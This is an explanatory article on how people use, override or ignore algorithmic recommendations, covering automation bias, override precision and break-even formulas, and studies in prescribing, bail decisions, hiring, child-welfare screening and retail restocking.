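# Training people to use, override or ignore algorithmic recommendations

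## Using, overriding and ignoring a recommendation

A *recommendation* is a decision or action that an algorithm proposes and a person can still change. Software now makes recommendations in hospitals, courts, shops and vehicles. The *operator* is the person who receives the recommendation and whose action decides what happens. The *system outcome* is what the patient, defendant or customer ends up with, and it depends on both the quality of the software and what the operator does with it. Organisations therefore train their operators, write rules about when they may depart from a recommendation, and reward or penalise them for doing so. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying these issues decades ago, mostly in aviation and industrial process control.

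### One alert, four outcomes

A junior doctor admits a patient to hospital and enters a list of medicines into the electronic prescribing system. The system displays a warning that one of them may harm the patient. The doctor can remove that medicine, or give a reason and prescribe it anyway.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to each prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulation. Every patient's list held one medicine that was plainly dangerous for that patient, and the rest were safe. For three patients, checking software flagged the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. For the last three, the students had no checking software. A standard drug reference was always available on screen, and students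 could use it to check any alert.

An alert could be right or wrong, and the student could follow it or not:

| | Student follows the alert | Student prescribes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is right | Patient avoids a dangerous drug (91.7%) | Patient gets a dangerous drug (8.3%) |
| Alert is wrong | Patient goes without a needed drug (64.3%) | Patient gets the needed drug (35.7%) |

Across both rows, the students followed about 78% of alerts, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they were right to. An employer wants *appropriate reliance*, which means following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this from trust, which is an attitude, and from plain reliance, which is only the behaviour of taking the advice. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate tool will get good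 results but still be unable to tell its good advice from its bad.

Two measures show how well people choose which recommendations to override. *Override precision* is the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong. *Override recall* is the share of wrong recommendations that people overrode. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study rejected 155 alerts, 127 of which were wrong, so precision was 82%. But there were 356 wrong alerts in total, so recall was only 36%. The precision figure also depends heavily on the study's design, in which about half of all alerts were wrong. If one alert in twenty were wrong and the students rejected right and wrong alerts at the same rates as before, precision would drop to about 18%, because right alerts would be so much more numerous that they would make up most of the rejections.

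### Overriding and ignoring

A person *overrides* a recommendation by considering it and deliberately doing something else, and *ignores* it by acting without taking it into account. The two can look identical in a computer log, which may show only that an alert appeared and the prescription went out unchanged.

The students who overrode a false alert commonly explained that the drug reference listed no such problem. Those who overrode a correct alert tended to write what the medicine was for, or that the patient usually took it. Both groups considered the alert and decided against it, but only the first group's reason bears on whether the alert was true.

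Clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, ignored some recommendations during live care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses a large language model (software that generates text) to review a clinician's notes during the visit and return a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician may then leave the decision unchanged. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians and ran it unseen in the background for the other half, so Penda knew which alerts the second group would have received.

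At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who were shown the alerts and among those who were not. Penda's managers thought clinicians might not be seeing the alerts, might not be reading them, or might be reading them and choosing not to act. Only the last of these is an override. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late to matter.

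Different reasons for ignoring a recommendation call for different remedies. Penda sped up the software during the first month, then began coaching clinicians to write their notes during the visit and sending each one a personal score. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Korom and colleagues report that the fall followed both steps, but they don't separate the effects. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

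A later trial at the same company found no clear improvement in patient outcomes, although most of the advice was good. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%. Real advice often has several parts and can be partly followed, so the table of four outcomes is a simplification. Reviewers rated the assisted clinicians' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. Because failures were so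 rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

### Errors of commission and omission

A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, such as when a student drops a safe medicine because of a false alert. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, such as when a student prescribes a dangerous medicine because no alert appeared.

Lyell and colleagues' students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios when they had no checking software, and in 77.8% when the software was running but failed to flag it. The software's silence explains the difference of nearly 29 percentage points, although no one can tell whether it caused any particular miss. For commission errors, the rates were 7.4% without the software and 64.3% when it was wrong, a difference of 57 points.

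Both gaps result from *automation bias*, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. The students showed this bias even though they had been told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the drug reference. They had little experience of prescribing and were working in a simulation with no patient at risk, so the size of the effect may well differ among working doctors.

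*Complacency*, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. Operators with automation bias may follow wrong advice even when they do check, and Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people did so after calling up all the information they needed to see that the advice was wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats the two as overlapping problems that both centre on attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

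A more recent trial is consistent with this discouraging finding. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports how 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025 with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The course did not fully protect them from bad advice, but because every doctor had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

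The planted errors in both experiments are *seeded failures*, meaning wrong or missing outputs introduced on purpose, in training or in live work, to see whether operators catch them.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The most widely used vocabulary for these problems comes from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, which divides people's dealings with automation into four categories. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

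Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to a mistake about base rates. Suppose a fault occurs in one case in a thousand, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases. In a thousand cases it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who stops responding has correctly noticed that most of the alarms are false.

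Misuse and disuse describe the operator's behaviour, and the obvious response to either is to retrain the operator. The scheme includes abuse because the cause can also lie in decisions made by designers and managers. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Penda found a small example in testing, when red alerts kept appearing for gaps in the patient's history that its clinicians could not realistically fill. Penda loosened the threshold, and more training in how to respond to alerts would not have fixed the problem.

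### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

"Too much" and "too little" trust are imprecise terms, because an operator can trust an alarm system to be right when it sounds and also when it stays quiet. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* calls the first response *compliance*, which means acting as the alarm indicates. It calls the second *reliance*, which in Meyer's narrow sense means not acting as long as no alarm sounds. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a study of airport baggage screening, directly measured compliance as the share of bags people rejected when the detection aid reported a target, and reliance as the share they passed when it reported none.

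Each response has its own justification. Compliance should depend on the chance that a hazard exists given an alarm, which statisticians call the positive predictive value:

PPV = P(hazard | alarm)

Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the chance that all is well given silence:

NPV = P(no hazard | no alarm)

A kitchen smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast has a low positive predictive value (PPV) and a very high negative predictive value (NPV). Its owner is right to doubt its alarms but trust its silence. False alarms lower the PPV, so in principle they should only make people less willing to act on an alarm, while missed hazards lower the NPV and should only make people less willing to rely on silence. In experiments, however, false alarms have also made people less willing to rely on silence.

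Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, recommend Meyer's terms because an observer can count both behaviours without guessing at anyone's state of mind. They also describe the excess of each. Over-compliance means accepting every suggestion without confirming it, and it ends in commission errors. Over-reliance means taking silence as proof that nothing is wrong, and it ends in omission errors. A course that teaches people to question alerts addresses only over-compliance. (Much recent research, including Raees and Papangelis's review, uses "reliance" more broadly, for taking a system's advice of any kind.)

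### Why the operator is part of the system

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's software did not recognise the truck, gave no collision warning and did not brake. The driver could have braked at any moment but did not, which in Meyer's terms was reliance on the absence of a warning.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare this crash with one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They argue that in both cases people had a way to intervene and didn't use it. The Tesla's driver had a brake pedal. Uber's managers could review how its test drivers behaved but, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), rarely did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the safeguards worked and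 that the failure lay in how people engaged with them.

The Tesla crash can also be blamed on the software, since the NTSB found that it could not identify a truck crossing its path, and a system that could would not have needed the driver to intervene. Raji and Dobbe reply that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. The companies had to expect such failures, so safety depended on the people who were meant to catch them. Two crashes cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that people given an override may not be ready to use it.

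Nor does the argument put the blame on the driver. The NTSB faulted Tesla's design for permitting long stretches of inattention, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley mean by abuse. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes over a principle from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "Operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs." Dobbe also sets out four things that anyone or anything in control of a process must have:

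- a goal, including the safety limits to respect
- the power to affect the process
- a way to observe its state
- a working model of how it behaves, which for a human controller includes a model of how the automation behaves

A brake pedal or an override button only lets a person act. The NTSB found that the Tesla driver's use of Autopilot showed a poor understanding of its limits, so the driver also lacked a working model of the system. Training can help build that model, but it can do much less about a display that hides what the automation is doing.

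### Two kinds of operator

The doctors and students in these studies are professionals who receive advice from a tool. They have their own expertise and other evidence to consult, and their standing mostly does not depend on agreeing with the software.

Other operators work under *algorithmic management*, the use of software and tracked data to assign, guide and evaluate people's work. A ride-hailing app offers a driver a fare, which the driver may be free to decline. But the app can record the refusal and use it to determine later offers. Declining even a bad recommendation can then put the driver at a disadvantage, and teaching drivers to spot bad recommendations achieves little if they can't risk declining them.

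Overriding a recommendation and ignoring it can be hard to tell apart. When Penda sent its clinicians their scores, it included each person's rank among colleagues, by decile, for how rarely they left a red alert unresolved. Korom and colleagues describe this as positive encouragement, and Penda had checked that its red alerts were generally of high quality. But the score counts a well-founded override the same as an alert that nobody read. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, the experts judged about 4% of the red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who rightly rejected such advice could drop in a ranking like Penda's.

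## When letting operators override improves results

Whether overrides help overall depends on how many of the overridden recommendations were wrong and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A clinician, for example, may harm a patient by following unsafe advice or by rejecting sound advice.

### The break-even point

Suppose a decision has only two options, such as releasing or detaining a defendant, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation leaves an error uncaught, at a cost of B. An operator who overrides a right recommendation spoils it, at a cost of C. If p is the override precision, the average override saves pB and costs (1 − p)C, so overriding pays only when

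p > C / (B + C)

If the two mistakes cost the same, more than half of all overrides must hit wrong recommendations. That is a demanding standard when the tool is usually right. Imagine 1,000 cases in which the tool gets 900 right, and an operator who overrides 80 times:

| | Operator follows | Operator overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |

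This operator is better than chance at spotting wrong recommendations, with a precision of 37.5% compared with 10% for someone who overrides at random. But the overrides correct 30 errors and introduce 50, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. A manager who heard only about the 30 corrections would think the operator was improving the results.

If an uncaught error does nine times as much harm as a spoiled recommendation, the break-even precision drops to 10%, and the same 80 overrides prevent 270 units of harm while causing 50. The overrides reduce total harm once B is more than about 1.7 times C. At nine to one, even random overriding would break even, which suggests that someone should also adjust the tool.

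The harm from a mistake usually depends on the direction of the override. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, 82% of the alerts that students rejected were false, which is well above half. But rejecting a true alert gives the patient a dangerous drug, while obeying a false one only withholds a useful drug. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, at least 90% of rejected alerts must be false to justify rejecting them, and the students fell short of that. Removing a drug that the software had *not* flagged would need to be right only 10% of the time. An average over all overrides can therefore hide the fact that one kind helps and another does harm.

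The formula leaves out the operator's time. It also overstates the benefit of overrides when there are more than two options, because an operator can replace a wrong dose with a different wrong dose.

### Three settings where overrides lost on average

In real work it is often hard to tell which recommendations were wrong. If a judge jails someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved.

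*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who handled 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The law required them to consider only whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, so the researchers had a clear measure of success.

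A judge might override the algorithm just because they are more reluctant to jail people, which reflects their view about B and C, not their skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm *at that judge's own release rate*. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did, but released more of them, would score the same as the algorithm.

To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk-score cutoff to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had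 decided.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The 90% figure is more certain than the 69% figure, which could plausibly be as low as about 40%. Results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones.

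A firm can run a cleaner test by choosing at random whether to follow the software or the person. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing slow-selling products from particular stores, and its merchants, the head-office buyers who choose the stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months the retailer ignored the merchants' overrides in randomly selected stores and honoured them in others. Profits were 5.77% lower where it honoured them, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

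Hiring managers also tended to get worse results the more they overrode recommendations. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to call-centre or data-entry work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The firms' main problem was turnover, since the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

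Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, and an increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate went with a 6–7% shorter stay. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something good about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

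The study did not assign exception rates at random, and the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have overridden the test. But the pattern held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, when such refusals matter less. Greens and yellows who were passed over but hired at the same workplace a month or more later also stayed roughly 12–14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens passed over in favour of yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers also found no evidence that frequent exceptions brought in more productive workers.

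The people who overrode the algorithm most often were not, as a group, those best able to improve on its recommendations. These results don't show that every override was a mistake or that having no overrides would be best.

### What the operator knows

An operator can beat a good tool only by using information the tool doesn't have, which economists call *private information*, or by using the same information better. The car-parts merchants had private information about parts that were new to the market, and their overrides on those parts raised profits by more than 23%. Their overrides lost money on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

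A new part has no sales history for software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through the dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows which parts are starting to fail long before the retailer sells any, and the merchants talk to manufacturers all the time. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned about these conversations from interviews. The experiment shows that the merchants did better on new products, but not why.

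Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of government data into a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, staff need a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real values, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong.

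In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. They were much worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly did so only in the top band. Staff investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that mark.

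De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong if it differs from the one the model should have produced. Their main result is therefore that staff could make up for bad data, which is easier than predicting better than a working model. Some evidence suggests that staff were also right about the families. The county later offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated in the 11–15 band, compared with 15% of other cases in the band.

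Staff may never have suspected a fault. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but can't tell from their data. Overrides can also serve aims other than accuracy. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova add that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the decisions staff made with the tool than in the algorithm's output alone.

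Some of the bail judges, an estimated 10%, also used private information well enough to beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who probably did worse than the algorithm with the rest, and found that the two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The groups didn't clearly differ in experience, sex, race or political party.

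To find out why one group of judges made better decisions than the other, the researchers built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts the algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs. So whatever else the judges considered improved the better group's decisions and worsened the other group's.

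### Noise and bias

The extra material that misled the worse judges consisted of *noise*, which is variation in judgement unrelated to the case, and *bias*, which is a consistent lean in the wrong direction.

Angelova and colleagues found a good example of noise affecting judges' decisions. Judges occasionally hear the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, from which they can learn almost nothing about the next defendant. Over the four shifts after such a case, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The additional defendants detained were mostly people the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct did not measurably fall.

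The worse judges also showed signs of bias. They were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to demand bail money. The worse judges put more weight on race, and the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

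This evidence is only suggestive. The better judges more often ordered drug treatment or supervision as a condition of release. If those measures prevented arrests, part of these judges' advantage came from them rather than from more accurate predictions. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably. But they don't just reflect luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

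Pressure to agree with the algorithm doesn't seem to improve results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), just before an election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

The hiring managers had a lot of private information, including from CVs and interviews. Hoffman and colleagues can't tell whether the managers made exceptions out of prejudice or by honest mistake, but the result for the firm is the same. They cite psychological research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to read candidates. An impression from an interview can feel as solid as a family's file, but the hotline staff's files contained the facts missing from the faulty score. An employer therefore has to find out not only whether operators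 know things that the tool doesn't, but also whether those things predict the outcome and whether operators give them sensible weight.

Whether overrides improve results is harder to find out for some jobs than for others. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to complex, highly skilled work, where a manager's private impressions may be more useful. In the jobs they studied, people worked alone at a single task. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they had hired, so the managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

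### When the tool gets better

The tools in these studies were fairly simple. The bail algorithm added up points for things like age and past arrests. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

The 1,000-case example shows why a better tool makes overriding harder to justify. Suppose the tool improves from 90% to 99% right, and the operator still catches 30% of its errors and spoils the same share of its right answers as before. The operator now corrects 3 errors and spoils 55 right answers. Precision falls from 37.5% to about 5%, although the operator is no less skilled.

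A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI, and to do worse than it when the AI was stronger. The pooled experiments used older systems, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect now. The direction of the effect matters more, because AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks.

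Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions that required specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents or detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions. The model alone got 68.9% right, and the majority answer of the people who tried each question was right 49.9% of the time. Using the human answer when the model's confidence was low raised accuracy by 0.4 points, to 69.3%.

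People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have answered about 78% correctly. The actual rule fell far short of that because the model's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong as when it was right, so it was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

Xu and colleagues also took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The improvement came mostly from people adopting right answers. Accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong, so the help did little to make people better at overriding it. The participants were online volunteers answering questions outside their own work, and specialists with private information might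 well do better.

### Combining independent judgements

Most of these systems show the operator a recommendation and then ask for a decision. An organisation can instead collect the operator's and the AI's judgements separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, argue for a method they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and one AI, but the second person has to judge only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

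Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. They simulated the tree's decisions by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice, then compared the results with the judgements of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. Nobody tested it in a working clinic or court, where a tiebreaker might guess that the first two judgements had clashed and behave differently.

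The advantage came from how each method settled disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases:

| When person and AI disagree | Person shown the advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (21% of all cases) | Switches to the AI's answer 34% of the time | Sides with the AI 71% of the time |
| AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | Keeps own answer 80% of the time | Rejects the AI's answer 47% of the time |

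People who had already formed a view tended to stick to it. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often than not, even when it disagreed with them. On these averages, about 43% of the recommendations they overrode were wrong, below the 50% needed to break even if overriding a correct recommendation is as bad as following a wrong one. Almost exactly 50% of those the tiebreakers overrode were wrong. This implies that the tree was, on average, about as accurate as the AI alone, and that it beat ordinary advice mainly because people overrode fewer correct recommendations.

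Its performance also depends on how good the people are. If each person is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The terms cover the case where the first person and the AI are both right, and the two cases where only one of them is right and the tiebreaker agrees with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time, which is worse than using the AI alone. With people at 70%, the tree is more accurate than the AI only when the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. People and AI often find the same cases hard, so their errors are not independent, which reduces the benefit further.

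The tree also does worse when the AI is wrong, scoring about 12 points lower than people with advice on those cases. A hospital that considers one kind of AI error much worse than the opposite kind might accept lower overall accuracy to catch more of those errors, for the reasons discussed with the break-even formula. The tree also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and the tiebreaker was close to chance.

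The extra staff are the main expense. The tree required a second person in 22% of cases in the dataset with the fewest disagreements and 49% in the one with the most. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to senior staff, such as experienced diagnosticians. Compared with working from AI advice, a weak first judge gained about 17 points when paired with a strong tiebreaker and lost about one point when paired with a weak one.

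## Choosing the rules for overrides

An organisation that allows overrides must also decide how many to accept, in which direction, and how much trouble each one should cause the operator. It can't just ask for good overrides, because an operator who makes a bad one generally believes it is good. The main rules differ in what they cost the operator and which overrides they stop:

| Rule | Cost to the operator | Overrides it stops | When it suits |
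|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Loss of control | All of them, good and bad | Many small decisions on which operators know little that the software doesn't |
| Free overrides | Almost none | None | Cases where operators have useful private information |
| A limited number | Having to choose between cases | Those the operator values least | Operators who can tell their strong doubts from their weak ones |
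| A written reason or approval | Time, and perhaps a supervisor's goodwill | Those that don't seem worth the trouble | Decisions where one direction is much more dangerous |
| Small adjustments only | Little | Large departures | Operators who would otherwise abandon the tool |
| Fixed priority for one source | No choice in the moment | Any that go against that source | Emergencies in which several people must act together |

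### None, free or limited

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested the first three rules at a large Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. Its software recommends how to restock them from about 4,000 products. The researchers randomly assigned each of 553 workers to one rule. Some could not override the software, some could override it freely, and some could make at most two *downward overrides* per machine. A downward override means stocking less of a product than the software recommended.

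Free overrides reduced inventory by 1.95% but also reduced sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides reduced inventory by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, without harming sales. If the limit had blocked a third of the overrides at random, sales should still have fallen by roughly 0.8%, about two-thirds of the loss under free overrides.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to *selective filtering*, in which workers with only two overrides save them for the products where they matter most. Suppose a worker wants to cut five products, and the cuts have an 80%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 30% chance of being right. Making all five gives an average of 2.7 right cuts and 2.3 wrong ones. Making only the two most likely to be right gives 1.5 right and 0.5 wrong. If a wrong cut costs as much as a right one saves, the net gain rises from 0.4 to 1.0, even though the worker corrects fewer of the software's errors.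 Choosing two of the five at random would give an average net gain of only 0.16.

To check that workers had chosen better, the researchers estimated *local average treatment effects*. In its simplest form, this method divides the difference in sales between two groups by the difference in how often they overrode recommendations. The result is the average effect of the overrides that happened only because the rule allowed them. The estimates confirmed that workers under the limit picked better products to override.

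The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives, and for products whose sales were still growing. The last result fits the car-parts experiment, in which merchants' overrides helped on new products and lost money on mature ones. A limit forces people to choose, but to choose well they still need to know something about the product and have a reason to care. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a personalised policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but the simulation can't show how workers would respond to having different rules from their colleagues.

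Downward overrides in particular are worth limiting because when a product sells out, the sales record doesn't show how many more people would have bought it. A worker who stocks eight cans, sells all eight and concludes that demand is eight shows *censorship bias*, and may see no reason to stock more next time. *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, by Özdemir and Tenhiälä, links this bias to downward changes to automated supermarket orders and to shortages that the stores cause themselves.

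A fixed limit works badly when the software suddenly gets much worse. If Allegheny County had allowed its hotline staff only a couple of overrides each, they could not have made up for the faulty data that gave so many families the wrong score. Operators therefore need a way to report suspected faults without using up their overrides. Operators may also get round a limit. For example, a limit on cutting order quantities doesn't stop a store manager from delaying the whole order. Managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't.

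Banning overrides avoids these problems and saves people's time. Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* describes a comparison at Tmall, a Chinese online retailer, in which algorithms made the final decisions about restocking. The algorithms were best suited to slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes, which bring in little money but take a long time to forecast. Leaving these goods to algorithms can free human buyers to concentrate on the top sellers. But a ban leaves nobody on the spot able to correct a bad recommendation, and in some settings the law requires a person to have that power.

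Free overrides make most sense where operators have already shown that they can beat the tool. An employer will usually find it easier to identify the kinds of cases in which operators beat the tool than the individual operators who can do so. Angelova and colleagues' estimates were too imprecise to identify the better bail judges reliably, but the car-parts retailer could easily have allowed overrides on new parts and banned them on old ones.

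### Written reasons and approvals

Requiring a form or signature is a kind of *strategic friction*, the practice of deliberately making an action slower or harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which catalogues methods of human oversight, lists it as a way to prevent automation bias. To serve that purpose, the friction must apply to *accepting* a recommendation. If only people who override have to fill in a form, accepting becomes the easy choice, which could make automation bias worse.

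Following a recommendation sometimes takes more work than overriding it. In a field experiment at a Japanese drinks vending business, workers were unwilling to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, even though they had an incentive to increase sales. The main reason they gave was the extra work, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). An employer who wants fewer overrides should check how much work each choice involves before adding an override form.

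Operators also choose overrides differently under friction than under a limit. A limit leads them to compare possible overrides with each other, while a form leads them to weigh each override against the effort of filling in the form. A busy operator may therefore let a serious error stand, while a stubborn one fills in the form every time.

Friction is most useful when overrides in one direction are much more dangerous than in the other, because the organisation can apply it to that direction alone. Allegheny County, for example, requires approval to leave a highest-risk report uninvestigated, but not to investigate a low-risk one. By the break-even formula, an override that could leave a child in danger needs to be right far more often than one that adds an investigation.

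The wording of the override form also matters. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students often justified overriding a true alert by writing what the medicine was for. Requiring evidence that the *alert* was wrong might have made some of them look it up, and would also give a reviewer something to check.

### Small adjustments

A rule can let operators change a recommendation, but only slightly. The main benefit is that they keep using the tool. Algorithms consistently forecast better than people, but people often refuse to use them, especially after learning that the algorithms make mistakes, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

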